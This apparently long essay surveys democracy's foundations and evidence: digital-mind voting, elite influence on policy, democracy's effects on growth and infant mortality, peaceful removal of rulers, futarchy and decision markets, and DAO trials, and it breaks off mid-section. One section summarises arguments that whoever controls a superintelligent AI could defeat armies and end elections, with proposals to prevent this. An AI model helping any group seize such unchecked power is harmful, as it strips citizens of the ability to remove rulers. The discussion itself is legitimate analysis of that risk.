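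Animals have had official representatives as well. From 1992 to 2010, the Swiss canton of Zurich employed a lawyer to act for animals in cruelty cases. Swiss voters rejected, by 70.5% to 29.5%, a plan to require one in every canton. Such a lawyer can argue that an animal is suffering unlawfully, but people still decide how much its suffering should count.

### Minds that can be copied

One person, one vote works partly because it takes years to produce a new voter. The forum post *Ideas wanted* asks what would happen to democracy if human minds could run as software and be copied repeatedly. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers digital minds more generally, assuming that some could be conscious and matter morally as much as people do. If one such mind and each of its copies made a new copy every day, there would be about 67 million after 26 days, more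 than the number of voters in the United Kingdom. With equal votes, they could take control of taxes, welfare payments and property law.

Denying votes to digital minds would prevent elections from being decided by who can afford the most copies, but it would also deny an equal say to beings with an equal moral claim to one. Shulman and Bostrom suggest imagining that humans could duplicate themselves at will. People would probably change their constitutions so that buying "voting-clones" couldn't decide elections, perhaps by making anyone who creates a copy share voting power with it. Sharing seems fair on the day of copying, when the two minds agree about nearly everything. But it seems less fair ten years later, when they lead separate lives, much as it would seem unfair to make human parents share their votes with their adult children.

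Limiting how many times digital minds can be copied would protect equal voting better, though it would somewhat restrict reproductive freedom. Weighting votes by people's stakes wouldn't stop digital minds from outvoting humans. Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds might gain far more well-being than humans from the same resources, which would give them larger stakes and therefore most of the votes.

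Copying also makes capture easier, because whoever creates a mind might be able to choose what it wants. A company could produce a million voters who sincerely shared its aims. Counting their votes equally would be fair to each of them, but the result would mostly reflect what the company wanted.

### Equal votes and unequal influence

Even among people who can vote, influence may be far from equal. The best-known evidence is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They checked whether the US government adopted each of 1,779 policy changes within four years of national surveys asking about them between 1981 and 2002. They estimated how much adoption depended on the views of middle-income people, people at the 90th percentile of income, and major interest groups.

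Gilens and Page found that middle-income support was clearly related to policy when considered alone. But once they accounted for the preferences of affluent people and interest groups, its estimated effect fell to 0.03, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. The effect was 0.76 for affluent people and 0.56 for interest groups. The government adopted about 18% of changes that one in five affluent people supported, and about 45% of those that four in five supported. Middle-income people still often got what they wanted, because they usually wanted the same things as the affluent.

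That agreement also makes the two groups' influence hard to separate. The correlation between their views was 0.78. In 2015, Omar Bashir tested the statistical model on simulated data and found that it could greatly underestimate the influence of middle-income people. He also noted that it explained only about 7% of the variation in which policies the government adopted. In 2017, Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups were on opposite sides of only 185 of the 1,779 proposals, and that the affluent got their way on 53% of those.

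A 53% to 47% split is hard to reconcile with the claim that ordinary Americans have almost no influence. But on those 185 proposals the groups' support differed by only about 11 percentage points on average, so many of the disagreements were slight. Gilens had earlier found that when the groups were more than ten points apart, policy followed affluent views and had almost no relation to middle-income ones. The affluent probably have more influence, but how much more is uncertain. None of these studies can measure the power of billionaires, because the surveys include hardly any.

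Some of the inequality may arise because richer and better-educated people vote more often. Compulsory voting is the obvious remedy, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers have been unable to show that it makes policy more egalitarian. Australia may be an exception. Anthony Fowler estimated that when Australian states made voting compulsory, turnout rose by 24 percentage points and the Labor Party's share of the vote rose by 7 to 10 points. He also found that pension spending rose after the country adopted compulsory voting for national elections.

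## What elected government achieves, and the power to remove it

Elected governments could still be the least bad kind, even if voters know little and the affluent have more influence than everyone else, if the alternatives do worse. Democracies do better on simple averages. Between 1960 and 2010 their income per head averaged $8,149, compared with $2,074 in other countries, and 33 children died per thousand births, compared with 77. But a country may be both rich and democratic because of its history, so researchers study what happens when a country gains or loses democracy.

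### Democracy and growth

Those averages come from the best-known study of the question, *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, by Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019). The four economists followed 175 countries over those fifty years. They counted a country as democratic in a given year only if several independent ratings agreed. By that measure, they found 122 moves to democracy and 71 away from it.

Countries tend to become democracies just after their economies have slumped, so a simple before-and-after comparison would confuse the effects of democracy with those of the slump. To separate them, Acemoglu and his colleagues took account of each country's income in the previous four years:

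yₜ = βDₜ + γ₁yₜ₋₁ + γ₂yₜ₋₂ + γ₃yₜ₋₃ + γ₄yₜ₋₄ + country effect + year effect + error

Here y is the logarithm of GDP per head, and D is 1 if the country is a democracy that year and 0 otherwise. The country effect covers anything about a country that stays the same, such as its geography, and the year effect covers anything that affects all countries at once. They estimated that democracy raises income by 0.787% in the first year. Most of one year's income carries over to the next, so the gain builds up. The four γs add up to 0.963, which makes the long-run gain 0.787 / (1 − 0.963), or about 21%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 35%. Two other methods, one using waves of democratisation among neighbouring countries, gave estimates of 20% to 25%.

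The long-run figure depends heavily on how much income carries over from year to year. If the γs added up to 0.95, the same first-year gain would grow to only 16%. The equation also assumes that democracy has the same effect everywhere. The economist Markus Eberhardt showed in *Democracy Does Cause Growth: Comment* that leaving out a few chosen observations changes the results. When he let the effect differ between countries in *Democracy, Growth, Heterogeneity, and Robustness* (2022), the average long-run gain fell to about 10%. *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited* (2026) relaxes similar assumptions and also finds smaller long-run effects, which are all positive but mostly hard to distinguish from zero.

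Some critics doubt that democracy increases economic growth at all. *Democracy Does Not Cause Growth*, a working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, surveyed 165 country experts on why each country had become democratic. Countries that did so for reasons unrelated to economic turmoil showed no gain in growth afterwards. *Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century* (Narita, 2025) finds that democracy has reduced growth since 2000, and suggests that many democracies have turned to populism and protectionism, which hurt trade and investment.

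There may be too few countries to tell whether democracy makes them richer. Doucette (2024), in *What Can We Learn about the Effects of Democracy Using Cross-National Data?*, randomly paired real countries' income histories with other countries' political histories, added an effect of known size, and checked how often the standard method found it. Democracy would have to make countries about 16% richer for the method to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If the true gain were 5%, the statistically significant estimates would on average be more than double that. Doucette also ran 2,400 versions of the analysis on the real data, with different measures, periods and regions, and the average estimated gain was 9%.

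A gain of around 10% therefore seems a better guess than 20%, and it could be smaller. Spread over 25 years, 10% is about 0.4% a year. Evidence from countries that lost democracy is consistent with this. *Democracy in Decline* (Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt, 2025) studied democratic collapses between 1999 and 2023 and estimated that income per head fell by about 1.5% on average, and by 4% to 6% after two decades.

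All these comparisons sort countries into two groups. *The Political U* (Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio, 2026) adds a third, hybrid regimes, which mix elections with authoritarian rule, and extends the data to 2024. It estimates that hybrid regimes are about 20% poorer than they would be as either democracies or autocracies. If so, some of the apparent gain from democracy may come from ceasing to be a hybrid, and a full autocracy might gain little income by becoming a full democracy.

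### Better and worse autocracies

Economic growth varies much more among autocracies than among democracies. Tudor (2025), in *What Democracy Does . . . And Does Not Do*, reports that in every decade since the 1960s autocracies have been overrepresented among both the fastest-growing and the slowest-growing economies. Under one party, China went through the catastrophe of the Great Leap Forward around 1960 and grew rapidly from the 1980s. Democracy Action Lab's *The Influence of Democracy on Economic Growth* (2025) concludes that democracy's main economic advantage is steadier growth, since democracies don't generally grow faster.

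How much steadiness is worth depends partly on values. Suppose a country can grow 2% a year for thirty years, or take an even chance of growing 5% a year or shrinking 1% a year over the same period. Steady growth multiplies its income by 1.8. The gamble multiplies it by either 4.3 or 0.74, which averages 2.5. Someone who cares only about average income should prefer the gamble. Someone who thinks doubling a poor person's income matters as much as doubling a rich person's should be almost indifferent, and anyone who gives the poor more weight than that should prefer steady growth.

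Autocrats' growth figures may also be too high. Tudor cites a study by Christopher Magee and John Doces, who compared official growth rates with the night-time light that satellites record. They estimated that dictatorships overstate annual growth by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points.

### Infant deaths and famine

Most studies find that fewer infants die in democracies. Timothy Besley and Masayuki Kudamatsu, whom Tudor cites, put the difference at 17 deaths per thousand births between 1962 and 2002. But the effect varies greatly between countries. *Where has democracy helped the poor* (Ramos, Flores and Ross, 2020) looked at 61 transitions to democracy one at a time. Fewer children died after 21 of them, more died after eight, and the other 32 made no measurable difference, so the average effect was close to zero. Transitions mostly helped in Europe, but in Latin America they had no effect or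 did some harm.

Other recent results are more favourable. *Democracy Reduces Inequality* (Ho, Mabeu and Pongou, 2026) compared children within the same African families and found that democratisation narrowed the gap in infant deaths between more and less vulnerable groups. *The relationships between democratic experience, adult health, and cause-specific mortality* (Bollyky and colleagues, 2019) compared 15 countries that became democracies with weighted combinations of similar countries that didn't. After ten years, life expectancy at age 15, excluding deaths from HIV, was 3% higher in the new democracies.

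The economist Amartya Sen famously claimed that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy. He argued that rulers don't starve in famines, but that elections and a free press put them at risk of losing power if they allow one, and that newspapers also warn them early. India has had no major famine since it became independent in 1947. In China, famine killed around 30 million people between 1958 and 1961. Local officials had exaggerated their harvests, no newspaper could contradict them, and the government believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it had.

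One possible exception to Sen's claim is southern Sudan, where perhaps 250,000 people died of famine in 1988 under an elected government. However, war had prevented voting in much of the south, so the victims had little power to punish the government. Sen also acknowledged that Indian democracy had done much less about everyday hunger than about famine. Tudor similarly reports that democracies have no advantage in preventing child malnutrition or in immunisation coverage. Elections seem to work best against failures that are sudden and easy to see.

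### Two limits of the evidence

None of this research isolates the effect of choosing a society's aims by vote. Acemoglu and colleagues write that their measure of democracy captures "a bundle of institutions", including competitive elections, checks on the executive and, to a lesser extent, civil rights. These tend to improve together when a country becomes democratic, so it is hard to tell which of them matters.

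Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt (2023), in *How does democracy cause growth?*, tried to separate the effects of different parts of democracy. They found lasting benefits from clean elections, free expression and a legislature that can restrain the executive, while the benefits of independent courts and the rule of law faded after a decade or two. In their 2025 study of democratic collapses, the loss of clean elections accounted for most of the damage, and the loss of free expression for much less. The two studies agree most closely on the importance of elections. Elections may matter for health too, since *Democracy Matters for Child Health* notes that an apparent reduction in deaths from non-communicable diseases disappeared when researchers took free and fair elections out of their model.

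Even in a clean election, voters choose aims, policies and people together. To learn what voting on aims contributes, researchers would need countries that changed how they chose their aims but kept everything else the same, and there are hardly any.

Growth and survival are also aims that researchers picked. If voters decided to give up some growth for cleaner air, researchers who measured only growth would count the result as a failure, even if the voters got what they wanted. Narita's results may include an example, because he finds that democracy also slows the growth of carbon emissions and energy use. Evidence about infant deaths and famine is easier to interpret, because nearly everyone wants fewer infants to die and nobody wants a famine. For the same reason, it is little help in judging how well voting settles aims on which people disagree.

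The other limit is that the evidence, like Churchill's remark, covers only systems that people have tried. Even for those, cross-country data can't reliably show which countries benefit most from democracy. Doucette found that if democracy had no effect in half of countries and a large effect in the other half, a standard study would probably miss the difference.

### Dismissing rulers without violence

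The philosopher Karl Popper thought the usual question, "Who should rule?", was a mistake. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) he proposed asking instead how to arrange institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers can't do too much damage. On his view, what distinguishes a democracy is that people can get rid of their government without bloodshed. His argument goes roughly as follows:

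1. Any ruler may turn out to be cruel, incompetent or mistaken about what society should aim at.
2. No method of choosing rulers reliably excludes such people in advance.
3. People can often recognise a bad government once they have lived under it.
4. If they can't dismiss it peacefully, they must either endure it or fight.
5. Regular free elections let them dismiss it peacefully, and a ruler who expects an election has a reason to govern better.

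This defence requires much less of voters than the jury theorem does. They don't have to know which policies will work or agree on a ranking of aims. Even William Riker, who thought the "will of the people" incoherent, defended elections because they let voters remove officials.

The third step is the weakest. If voters punish governments for droughts, as Achen and Bartels found, then dismissal depends partly on luck. Even random dismissals would stop a bad ruler from staying for life, but they would give rulers no reason to govern well. Voters also notice some harms more easily than others. They can feel unemployment within a year, but a government that does nothing about emissions may have left office long before the damage arrives.

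Kudamatsu's research on sub-Saharan Africa offers some evidence that removal itself matters. He compared babies born to the same mother before and after multiparty elections. According to Tudor, infant mortality fell where an election produced a new leader but didn't change where the incumbent won or there was no contest. This fits Popper's argument well, though countries where incumbents can lose probably differ in other ways too.

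Voting a government out also lets a society revise its aims, because the new government can drop the old one's priorities. This is clumsy, since voters have to replace the whole government even if they want to keep some of its aims. The power to remove a government is a reason to keep electing whoever has the final say, whatever method they use to work out what people want. It doesn't show that voting is the best way to choose aims in the first place.

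### When losers accept defeat

Elections can remove a government only if the losers go. The political scientist Adam Przeworski defined democracy in 1991 as "a system in which parties lose elections", and asked why those parties don't fight instead. His answer is that they expect to do better by waiting for the next election. In a simplified version, a party that cares only about power accepts defeat if

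δpS > qS − C.

S is the value of a term in office, p is the party's chance of winning the next election, and δ is how much it values a future term relative to one now. q is its chance of winning by force, and C is how much it would lose by fighting.

Suppose S is 100, p is 0.4 and δ is 0.8. Waiting is worth 32. If force has an even chance of success and would cost 30, fighting is worth 20, so the party accepts defeat. If the winners rig the rules so that p falls to 0.1, waiting is worth only 8 and the party fights. If p stays at 0.4 but the stakes double, waiting is worth 64 and fighting 70, so the party also fights. Rights that protect the losers can therefore help to keep elections going, because they reduce what a party loses when it loses an election. A permanent minority, like the Catholics of Northern Ireland, has almost no chance of winning next time, so it has no reason of this kind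 to accept the result.

The evidence broadly fits. Tudor reports that ethnic civil wars are substantially more likely to break out during a new democracy's first two elections, when nobody knows whether the winners will allow a fair election next time. Countries that shared power widely after a civil war, such as Mozambique and South Africa, had more success. Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found that no democracy collapsed between 1950 and 1990 if it was richer than Argentina had been in 1975. One explanation is that people in rich countries have more to lose by fighting.

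A defeated president faces the same calculation, but the army might not obey. Presidents usually need many other people to help them stay in power illegally, and those people can refuse.

### Rulers who no longer need citizens

Artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, could remove that obstacle. The writer Michael Dickens argued in April 2026, in *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, that it would probably end liberal democracy even if it did exactly what its controllers wanted. His argument has three premises:

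1. Liberal democracy depends on a balance of power in which no single person or group can do too much damage.
2. Whoever controls an ASI could defeat any opposition, including an army.
3. Unless something prevents it, a small group will control the first ASI.

Elections and civil rights would therefore survive only if that group allowed them to. Dickens imagines that DARPA, the US military's research agency, builds the first ASI and the head of the project decides to seize power. The ASI would defeat any troops the president sent to capture the data centres, and DARPA could refuse an order from Congress to give up control.

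Przeworski's inequality gives the same result. With an ASI, q is close to 1 and C is close to zero, so fighting is worth nearly the full value of office. Waiting is always worth less, because a future victory is uncertain. A ruler who cared only about power would therefore never accept defeat.

A reader replying to Dickens mentions that even without an ASI that can win wars, AI could destroy democracy, perhaps gradually, by replacing human labour. Governments have always needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as soldiers, which gives citizens power between elections. The Belgian workers who went on strike against unequal votes in 1913 could stop factories, but a strike has little force if machines do the work. Oil is a partial comparison because it lets governments raise money without taxing citizens much. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth makes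 countries less democratic, though Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, but it still needed workers and soldiers.

Several replies to Dickens question whether an ASI's controllers would seize power. One reader says that Robert Oppenheimer didn't take over the United States after building the atomic bomb, and that DARPA would probably hand an ASI to the government. This is a fair point about motives, but the comparison is weak because a bomb can't arrest protesters or collect taxes, so a dictator who has one still needs people to obey him. And if DARPA handed over the ASI, the president would have the power its controllers had. Democracy might continue for decades under a president who chose to respect it, but voters could no longer remove one who didn't.

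A better reply is that there might be no monopoly on ASI. If many groups had ASIs of similar strength, none could defeat all the others, and the balance of power might survive. This is an objection to the third premise, the least certain one because it depends on how fast AI improves and how far ahead the leader is. Dickens accepts that slow progress and widely shared control could preserve democracy. He doubts either will happen, because the most advanced models need supercomputers and AI companies are trying to make AI that improves itself. But a balance between a few companies or governments would protect them from one another without necessarily giving ordinary citizens any power.

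Dickens's other exception is an ASI that protects democracy and refuses orders to violate people's rights. The law might require developers to train it that way and to let outsiders check the training. However, nobody could be allowed to switch off this protection, so nobody could correct a mistake in it. Dickens also thinks democracy is only the best system so far, and that making it permanent would prevent people from adopting a better one.

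In August, Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, described how people might spread the power of AI gradually:

1. Give everyone a personal AI assistant that is capable but not superintelligent.
2. Improve AI by a small enough step that the new version couldn't defeat all the old ones combined.
3. Give everyone the new version, and repeat.

A developer that kept a new version for itself would risk a conflict with the rest of the world that it couldn't win. Dickens gives this plan a 1% to 10% chance of working. It could fail if attacking is easier than defending, since a few people could then do enormous damage with their own AIs. Competing ASIs might also start wars or threaten one another with terrible harm. And the plan wouldn't protect animals, who wouldn't have assistants.

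Dickens would rather pause the development of dangerous AI than try to keep each step small enough. Keeping the steps small would take a binding international treaty, monitoring of AI chips, and some way to shut down a developer that broke the rules. He argues that countries that could agree on all that could agree to a pause instead, which would be safer and probably no harder.

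## Voting on values while betting markets choose policies

Futarchy keeps elections for choosing a society's goals but uses betting markets to choose the policies. Elected representatives would define how to measure success but would no longer pass laws on taxes, hospitals and roads. A proposal would become law if people betting on the measure clearly expected the proposal to raise it.

Hanson sets out the idea in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2000), which he revised in 2007. He makes three assumptions:

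1. Democracies fail largely because they don't make enough use of information that somebody already has.
2. Speculative markets, where people buy and sell in the hope of a profit, are the best institutions we know for gathering information.
3. We can tell, after the fact, rich and happy nations from poor and miserable ones.

Good evidence supports the second assumption. Anyone who spots a wrong price can make money by correcting it, and people who bet badly run out of money. Hanson cites research in which betting markets predicted American presidential elections better than major polls in 451 of 596 comparisons, and in which a market predicted Hewlett-Packard's printer sales better than the company's official forecasts six times out of eight. But those questions had answers within months, and the bets didn't affect the outcomes.

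Futarchy requires a stronger assumption than Hanson's third, which is easy to accept. Few people would dispute his example that Swedes are on average more satisfied with their lives than Ethiopians, but they might well disagree about whether Sweden would be better off with slightly higher incomes and slightly smaller forests. Most policies make differences of about that size.

Hanson leaves values to voters because he prefers to change one part of a system at a time. But he thinks the voting process could be slower and less expert than today's legislatures if values change more slowly than beliefs and take less expertise to judge.

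### How a bet becomes a law

Suppose a country's representatives have defined an index that gives half its weight to income and half to nature, and somebody proposes a carbon tax. The process would go roughly like this:

1. The proposer pays a fee. Hanson suggests, as an illustration, $100,000, which the government returns tenfold if the proposal passes.
2. An exchange opens two markets in a contract that will pay $1 for every point the index stands at in ten years. Trades in one market count only if the tax becomes law, and trades in the other count only if it doesn't.
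3. Traders expect income to score 100 and nature 108 with the tax, and income 102 and nature 100 without it. The contract therefore trades at $104 in the first market and $101 in the second.
4. If the gap is clear and lasts, the tax becomes law. One test Hanson offers is a gap at least twice as large as the difference between buying and selling prices, averaged over each of two consecutive weeks.
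5. The exchange cancels all trades in the second market and returns the money.
6. Ten years later, official agencies publish the index. If it is 103, people who bought at $104 lose $1 per contract and people who sold gain $1.

A trader who expects the index to reach 106 with the tax can buy at $104 and hope to make $2. Her buying pushes the price up towards her estimate. She doesn't need to guess whether the tax will pass, because she gets her money back if it fails. But if it passes, nobody can find out whether $101 was a good estimate of the index without the tax.

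The same forecasts can produce the opposite decision if the weights change.

| Weight on income and nature | Index with the tax | Index without it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 104 | 101 | The tax becomes law |
| 80% and 20% | 101.6 | 101.6 | No clear gap, so no tax |
| 90% and 10% | 100.8 | 101.8 | No tax |

If an oil company couldn't persuade traders that the tax would fail, it could campaign to cut nature's weight in the index below 20%. Under futarchy, much of the conflict over policies would become conflict over how to define the index.

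That might be an improvement, because a single weight affects every policy. Cutting nature's weight to stop the tax would also loosen fishing limits and favour new roads, so the company would have to fight people who don't care about the tax. Dropping one unpopular policy would also be harder. Carney could scrap Canada's consumer carbon tax in a day, but under futarchy he would have had to change the traders' minds or the country's index.

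Narrow additions to the index, such as extra points for building a politician's favourite road, avoid this drawback. Hanson would let courts strike out such additions, much as they stop tax laws from singling out one person. He thinks that at worst the country would end up with something like ordinary democracy. But he also wants the index to be able to reward actions that people value for their own sake, so judges would struggle to enforce the ban if a politician said she valued the road that way.

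### Choosing the index

Even Hanson's simplest indexes contain ethical choices. One of them adds up the square roots of the incomes of different groups. If two equally large groups have incomes of 100 and 400, the score is 10 + 20 = 30. If each has 225, the score is still 15 + 15 = 30, so making the groups equal offsets a 10% fall in total income, from 500 to 450. Hanson also suggests a relative weight of 10% for any person anywhere in the world, and 50% for allies, possible children and likely migrants, which partly settles who counts.

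Robin Hanson expects representatives to start with an index like GDP and amend it. Supporters of a change would point to real or imagined choices that the new index gets right and the old one gets wrong, and opponents would do the reverse. Peter McCluskey suggested to him that juries or legislators could instead judge a random sample of hypothetical choices between national outcomes. The official index would be the formula that traders expected to match those judgments most often. Betting would then help describe people's values, but the values would still come from the jurors or legislators.

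Votes on index weights can still be affected by cycles and tactical voting. Hanson's general reply, in *Response to Suri Re Futarchy*, is that a proposal need not solve every problem as long as it doesn't make the others worse. He also argues that anyone who wants to act consistently must combine all their values into a single scale. That is a good argument for one person, but a country whose citizens disagree may have no consistent set of values. He has more recently suggested giving government a long-term goal that people hold sacred.

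### Whether values and beliefs can be separated

The economist Tyler Cowen says he is closer to Hanson's views than almost anyone, but in *Where do I disagree with Robin Hanson?* (2007) he doubts that values and beliefs separate so easily and expects futarchy to work only very partially. He also thinks elections matter less for finding good policies than for letting people express themselves and for keeping up public morale and cohesion.

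One difficulty is that sensible weights depend on facts, as Jason Brennan argued. Futarchy could supply some of those facts, since traders could bet on income and nature separately, and representatives could then see which policies each set of weights would bring. In the example, any weight on nature well above 20% would bring a carbon tax. But the more clearly representatives can see this, the easier it is for those who already oppose the tax to choose weights that defeat it, in which case they would be indirectly voting on policies again.

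People also discover what they value by living with a policy. Before Stockholm tried charging drivers to enter the city centre in 2006, surveys found more opponents than supporters. Traffic fell by about a fifth, and a narrow majority of the city's voters then chose to keep the charge. Some had probably changed their beliefs about whether it would work. Others may have found that they cared more about quiet streets than they had realised, and would have given them too little weight in a vote on values a year earlier.

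Hanson's design partly allows for such changes. Besides the market on today's index, he would have a second market on the index as representatives will define it in, say, a year. If traders expect a policy to do badly on that later index, they can block it. This protects people from policies they would come to regret, or that exploit a mistake in the index. But a policy like Stockholm's, if people would appreciate it only after trying it, would still fail on today's index and never get a trial.

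Hanson mentions another option, making today's index depend partly on how representatives will define welfare twenty years from now. This would credit policies for serving values people have yet to discover, but it would also reward any policy that led later representatives to adopt an easier standard. Hanson would forbid markets to approve policies that substantially influence how the country defines or measures welfare, but policies on schools, immigration and broadcasting all affect what future voters want.

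Some values are hard to put into any index. Hanson replies that a poor measure is better than none. For example, several independent commissions could rank city centres for beauty, and the index could use the median ranking. The index could also subtract a large amount for every violation of a basic right, and a constitution could let courts reject policies that violate rights.

This works if only results matter, but some people also care about who decides. Citizens would have an equal vote on the index but not an equal say on the laws that follow. Hanson answers that elites already dominate the path from votes to laws through lobbying, the media and expert agencies, and he sees no reason to expect them to have more influence through betting. This is a reasonable reply to the charge that futarchy would make influence less equal, but it doesn't answer people who value taking part, whose objection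 is closer to Cowen's.

Abramowicz worried that a legislature would define the index badly. Hanson replied that people's judgments about particular cases contain errors too. He compared defining an index to fitting a curve to scattered points, where the curve should be simpler the more error the points contain. The comparison is fair when the errors are random. But if the index leaves out something important, such as loneliness, the same error will recur in every law the index affects.

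### Measures that become targets

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops working well once people aim for it. Parents who look after their own children add nothing to GDP. If two families pay each other to swap childcare, GDP rises although the children get no more care. A law that encouraged such swaps would raise an index based on GDP, and traders would correctly bet on that rise. Honest traders would make this problem worse, because they are paid to predict the index rather than how well people live.

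Hanson accepts that futarchy would magnify errors in the measure. He would fix this one by counting unpaid work at home, and he thinks errors are generally manageable, as they are when companies set targets for their managers. He also argues that people try to game the measure in every system, and that in a democracy the measure is votes. But voters can punish a government for something that nobody thought to measure, while traders can profit from it only if they expect a future index to include it.

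People may also tamper with the measurement. Hanson would have several agencies calculate the index separately and use the median, and he points out that most rich countries keep corruption in their long-term GDP figures to a tolerable level. But GDP doesn't currently decide which bills become law, so people would be more tempted to falsify an index that did. Betting has already led to tampering with simpler measures, although a national index would be much harder to manipulate. In *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (2026), Servan-Schreiber lists manipulated temperature readings and threats to journalists among recent scandals involving the betting sites Kalshi and Polymarket.

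### Wealthy traders and distant effects

Hanson doubts that rich people could buy policies by manipulating market prices, because manipulation attracts traders who profit by betting against it. If traders know that a billionaire is pushing up a price for reasons of her own, they can sell to her until it falls back. If they can only guess at her motives, they will sometimes correct too little and sometimes too much, so she adds noise without shifting the price on average. He cites laboratory and field studies that support this.

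The objection *What about the issue of out-of-band financial rewards skewing the betting process?* points out that wealthy traders may share a financial interest in which policy is chosen. For instance, most own stocks and would gain from a cut in interest rates. Hanson's theory implies that other traders would correct such a predictable bias if they had enough money.

Cancelled bets make this correction less reliable. Suppose the carbon tax would cost a company $50 million, so the company sells contracts in the market conditional on the tax and pushes the price from $104 down to $100. If it holds the price there, the tax fails, the exchange cancels the sales, and the company gets back everything it bet. Traders who bought at $100 expected to make $4 per contract, but they get only their money back. If enough of them buy to push the price back up, the tax passes and the company would lose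 about $4 on every contract it sold. But each trader has less reason to try than in an ordinary market, where a manipulator who is wrong loses money even if nobody stops her. A reader replying to the blogger Dynomight made a similar point.

Another worry is that many effects of a policy arrive decades later. Hanson replies that every way of choosing policies has to estimate distant effects, and asks why betting should do worse. Traders wouldn't need to wait for the result, since they could sell their contracts earlier. He would also pay bets in something like shares of a stock index fund, so the money earns a return until the bets are settled.

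This shows that futarchy is not uniquely bad at the long term. But markets predict well partly because people who are often wrong lose money, and with a thirty-year index they would lose it slowly. Markets also can't directly price the risk of human extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect the winnings. Hanson proposes that the index include official estimates of the risk of destruction that the country has already faced.

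### Correlation and cause

Dynomight made a more basic objection in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025). A conditional market estimates what will happen *if* a government adopts a policy, but the government needs to know what will happen *because* it adopts the policy, and the two can differ. People with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, so taking the vitamin reduces the risk of death much less than that comparison suggests.

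Dynomight describes a market on whether Tesla should fire Elon Musk. Suppose traders think a new chief executive would be slightly better, but have also heard that the chair of the board hates Musk and may want to ruin him. If she fires him, the rumour is probably true, and she may go on to damage the company. Tesla's price in the market that assumes she fires him would then be low, even though the firing itself would be good for the company.

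Hanson had recognised this problem from the start, and one of his solutions is to let the market make the decision, so that nobody's hidden motives affect it. Dynomight argues that this doesn't work either. In Dynomight's example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. People trade a contract on each coin that pays $1 for heads. The organisers flip whichever coin has the higher price and refund all bets on the other. Coin A is the better choice, but traders will pay more for B if they expect to learn which way it lands before the market closes, because if it always lands tails, its price will collapse and they will get their money back.

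Bolton Bailey ran this as a real experiment and revealed the truth about B a day before the market closed. Before that, people bid B far above A, as Dynomight had predicted. Dynomight acknowledged that the prices were right at the close, when everyone knew the truth.

Dynomight then proposed a version in which the market could close without warning. Each day there is a one in 30 chance that it closes and an equal chance that the organisers reveal the truth about B. The truth therefore comes out before the close half the time. If p is the price of B, and traders expect B to stay ahead of A until then,

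p = ½ × 0.59 + ½ × (0.59 × 1 + 0.41 × p).

The first term covers an early close, when the organisers flip B with a 59% chance of heads. The second covers an early reveal, after which buyers either win $1 or get p back. Solving for p gives about 74 cents, well above A's 60, so the organisers flip the worse coin if the market closes early. Here, this lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point. But on the same assumptions, B would stay ahead even if it had only a 43% chance of being an always-heads coin, and flipping it would then lower the chance of heads by 17 points.

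Hanson agrees in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that both cases produce misleading prices. He thinks this happens because new information arrives after traders set a price but before somebody decides. He would avoid it by letting insiders trade, announcing each decision shortly before making it, and, when the timing is uncertain, holding a new market at each possible decision time with "wait" as one of the options.

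He seems right that the flaw depends on this sequence, but governments would find the sequence hard to avoid. His own example rule averages prices over two weeks, so news in the second week can change a decision after people have traded in the first. A shorter period would reduce the problem but make it easier to pass a law by briefly manipulating prices.

Making some decisions at random is a cleaner solution. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson imagines rolling two dice before each decision and, if both show one, tossing a coin to settle it. Traders' bets would count only in those cases, because a random decision can't reveal anything about hidden information. But the government would then take the option it thought worse in about one decision in 72, and the exchange would cancel 35 bets in every 36. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that a market that always follows the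 highest forecast doesn't always reward honest forecasting. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) explains that the standard solution requires decision-makers to sometimes choose options with worse forecasts. It proposes asking people to forecast related quantities that everyone can observe whatever the decision.

### Trials with cryptocurrency organisations

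No country has tried futarchy. Most trials have taken place in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online groups that manage shared funds through software. Weiss (2026) writes in *Crypto's most controversial governance idea is making a comeback* that most DAOs resemble public companies, with members voting on proposals as shareholders do. Members hold tokens, which they can trade much like shares.

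MetaDAO, which launched in November 2023, lets DAOs make decisions through bets on the price of their own token. People trade the token in one market that assumes a proposal passes and in another that assumes it fails. Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy* counted 62 such decisions in nine DAOs by early 2025. The markets were small, having attracted $2.26 million of trading since May 2024, or about $219 a trade.

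The clearest results concern failing projects. Blockworks' *Umbra's ICO and MetaDAO's 'Unruggable' futarchy take center stage* reports that the investment fund mtnCapital raised about $5.7 million through MetaDAO in April 2025 and performed poorly. In September a market decision closed the fund and returned the remaining money to token holders. Early in 2026 the same thing happened to Ranger Finance, which had raised $8 million and allegedly misstated its revenue, according to SolanaFloor. These decisions protected investors from managers who might have kept the money. They were also fairly easy, because when a token trades for less than its share of the cash, returning the cash raises its value.

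MetaDAO still relies on human judgment. Blockworks reports that any three of six designated key-holders can remove or cancel proposals. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* argues that some control of this kind is necessary, because someone can design a proposal so that the token trades higher if it passes, without making the organisation more valuable.

Optimism, a network for cryptocurrency applications, compared futarchy with an expert committee. *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* describes how each method chose five of the same 22 projects for grants in 2025. The aim was to increase the total value, 84 days later, of assets deposited with projects on the network. After the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots, 430 forecasters remained, betting with play money.

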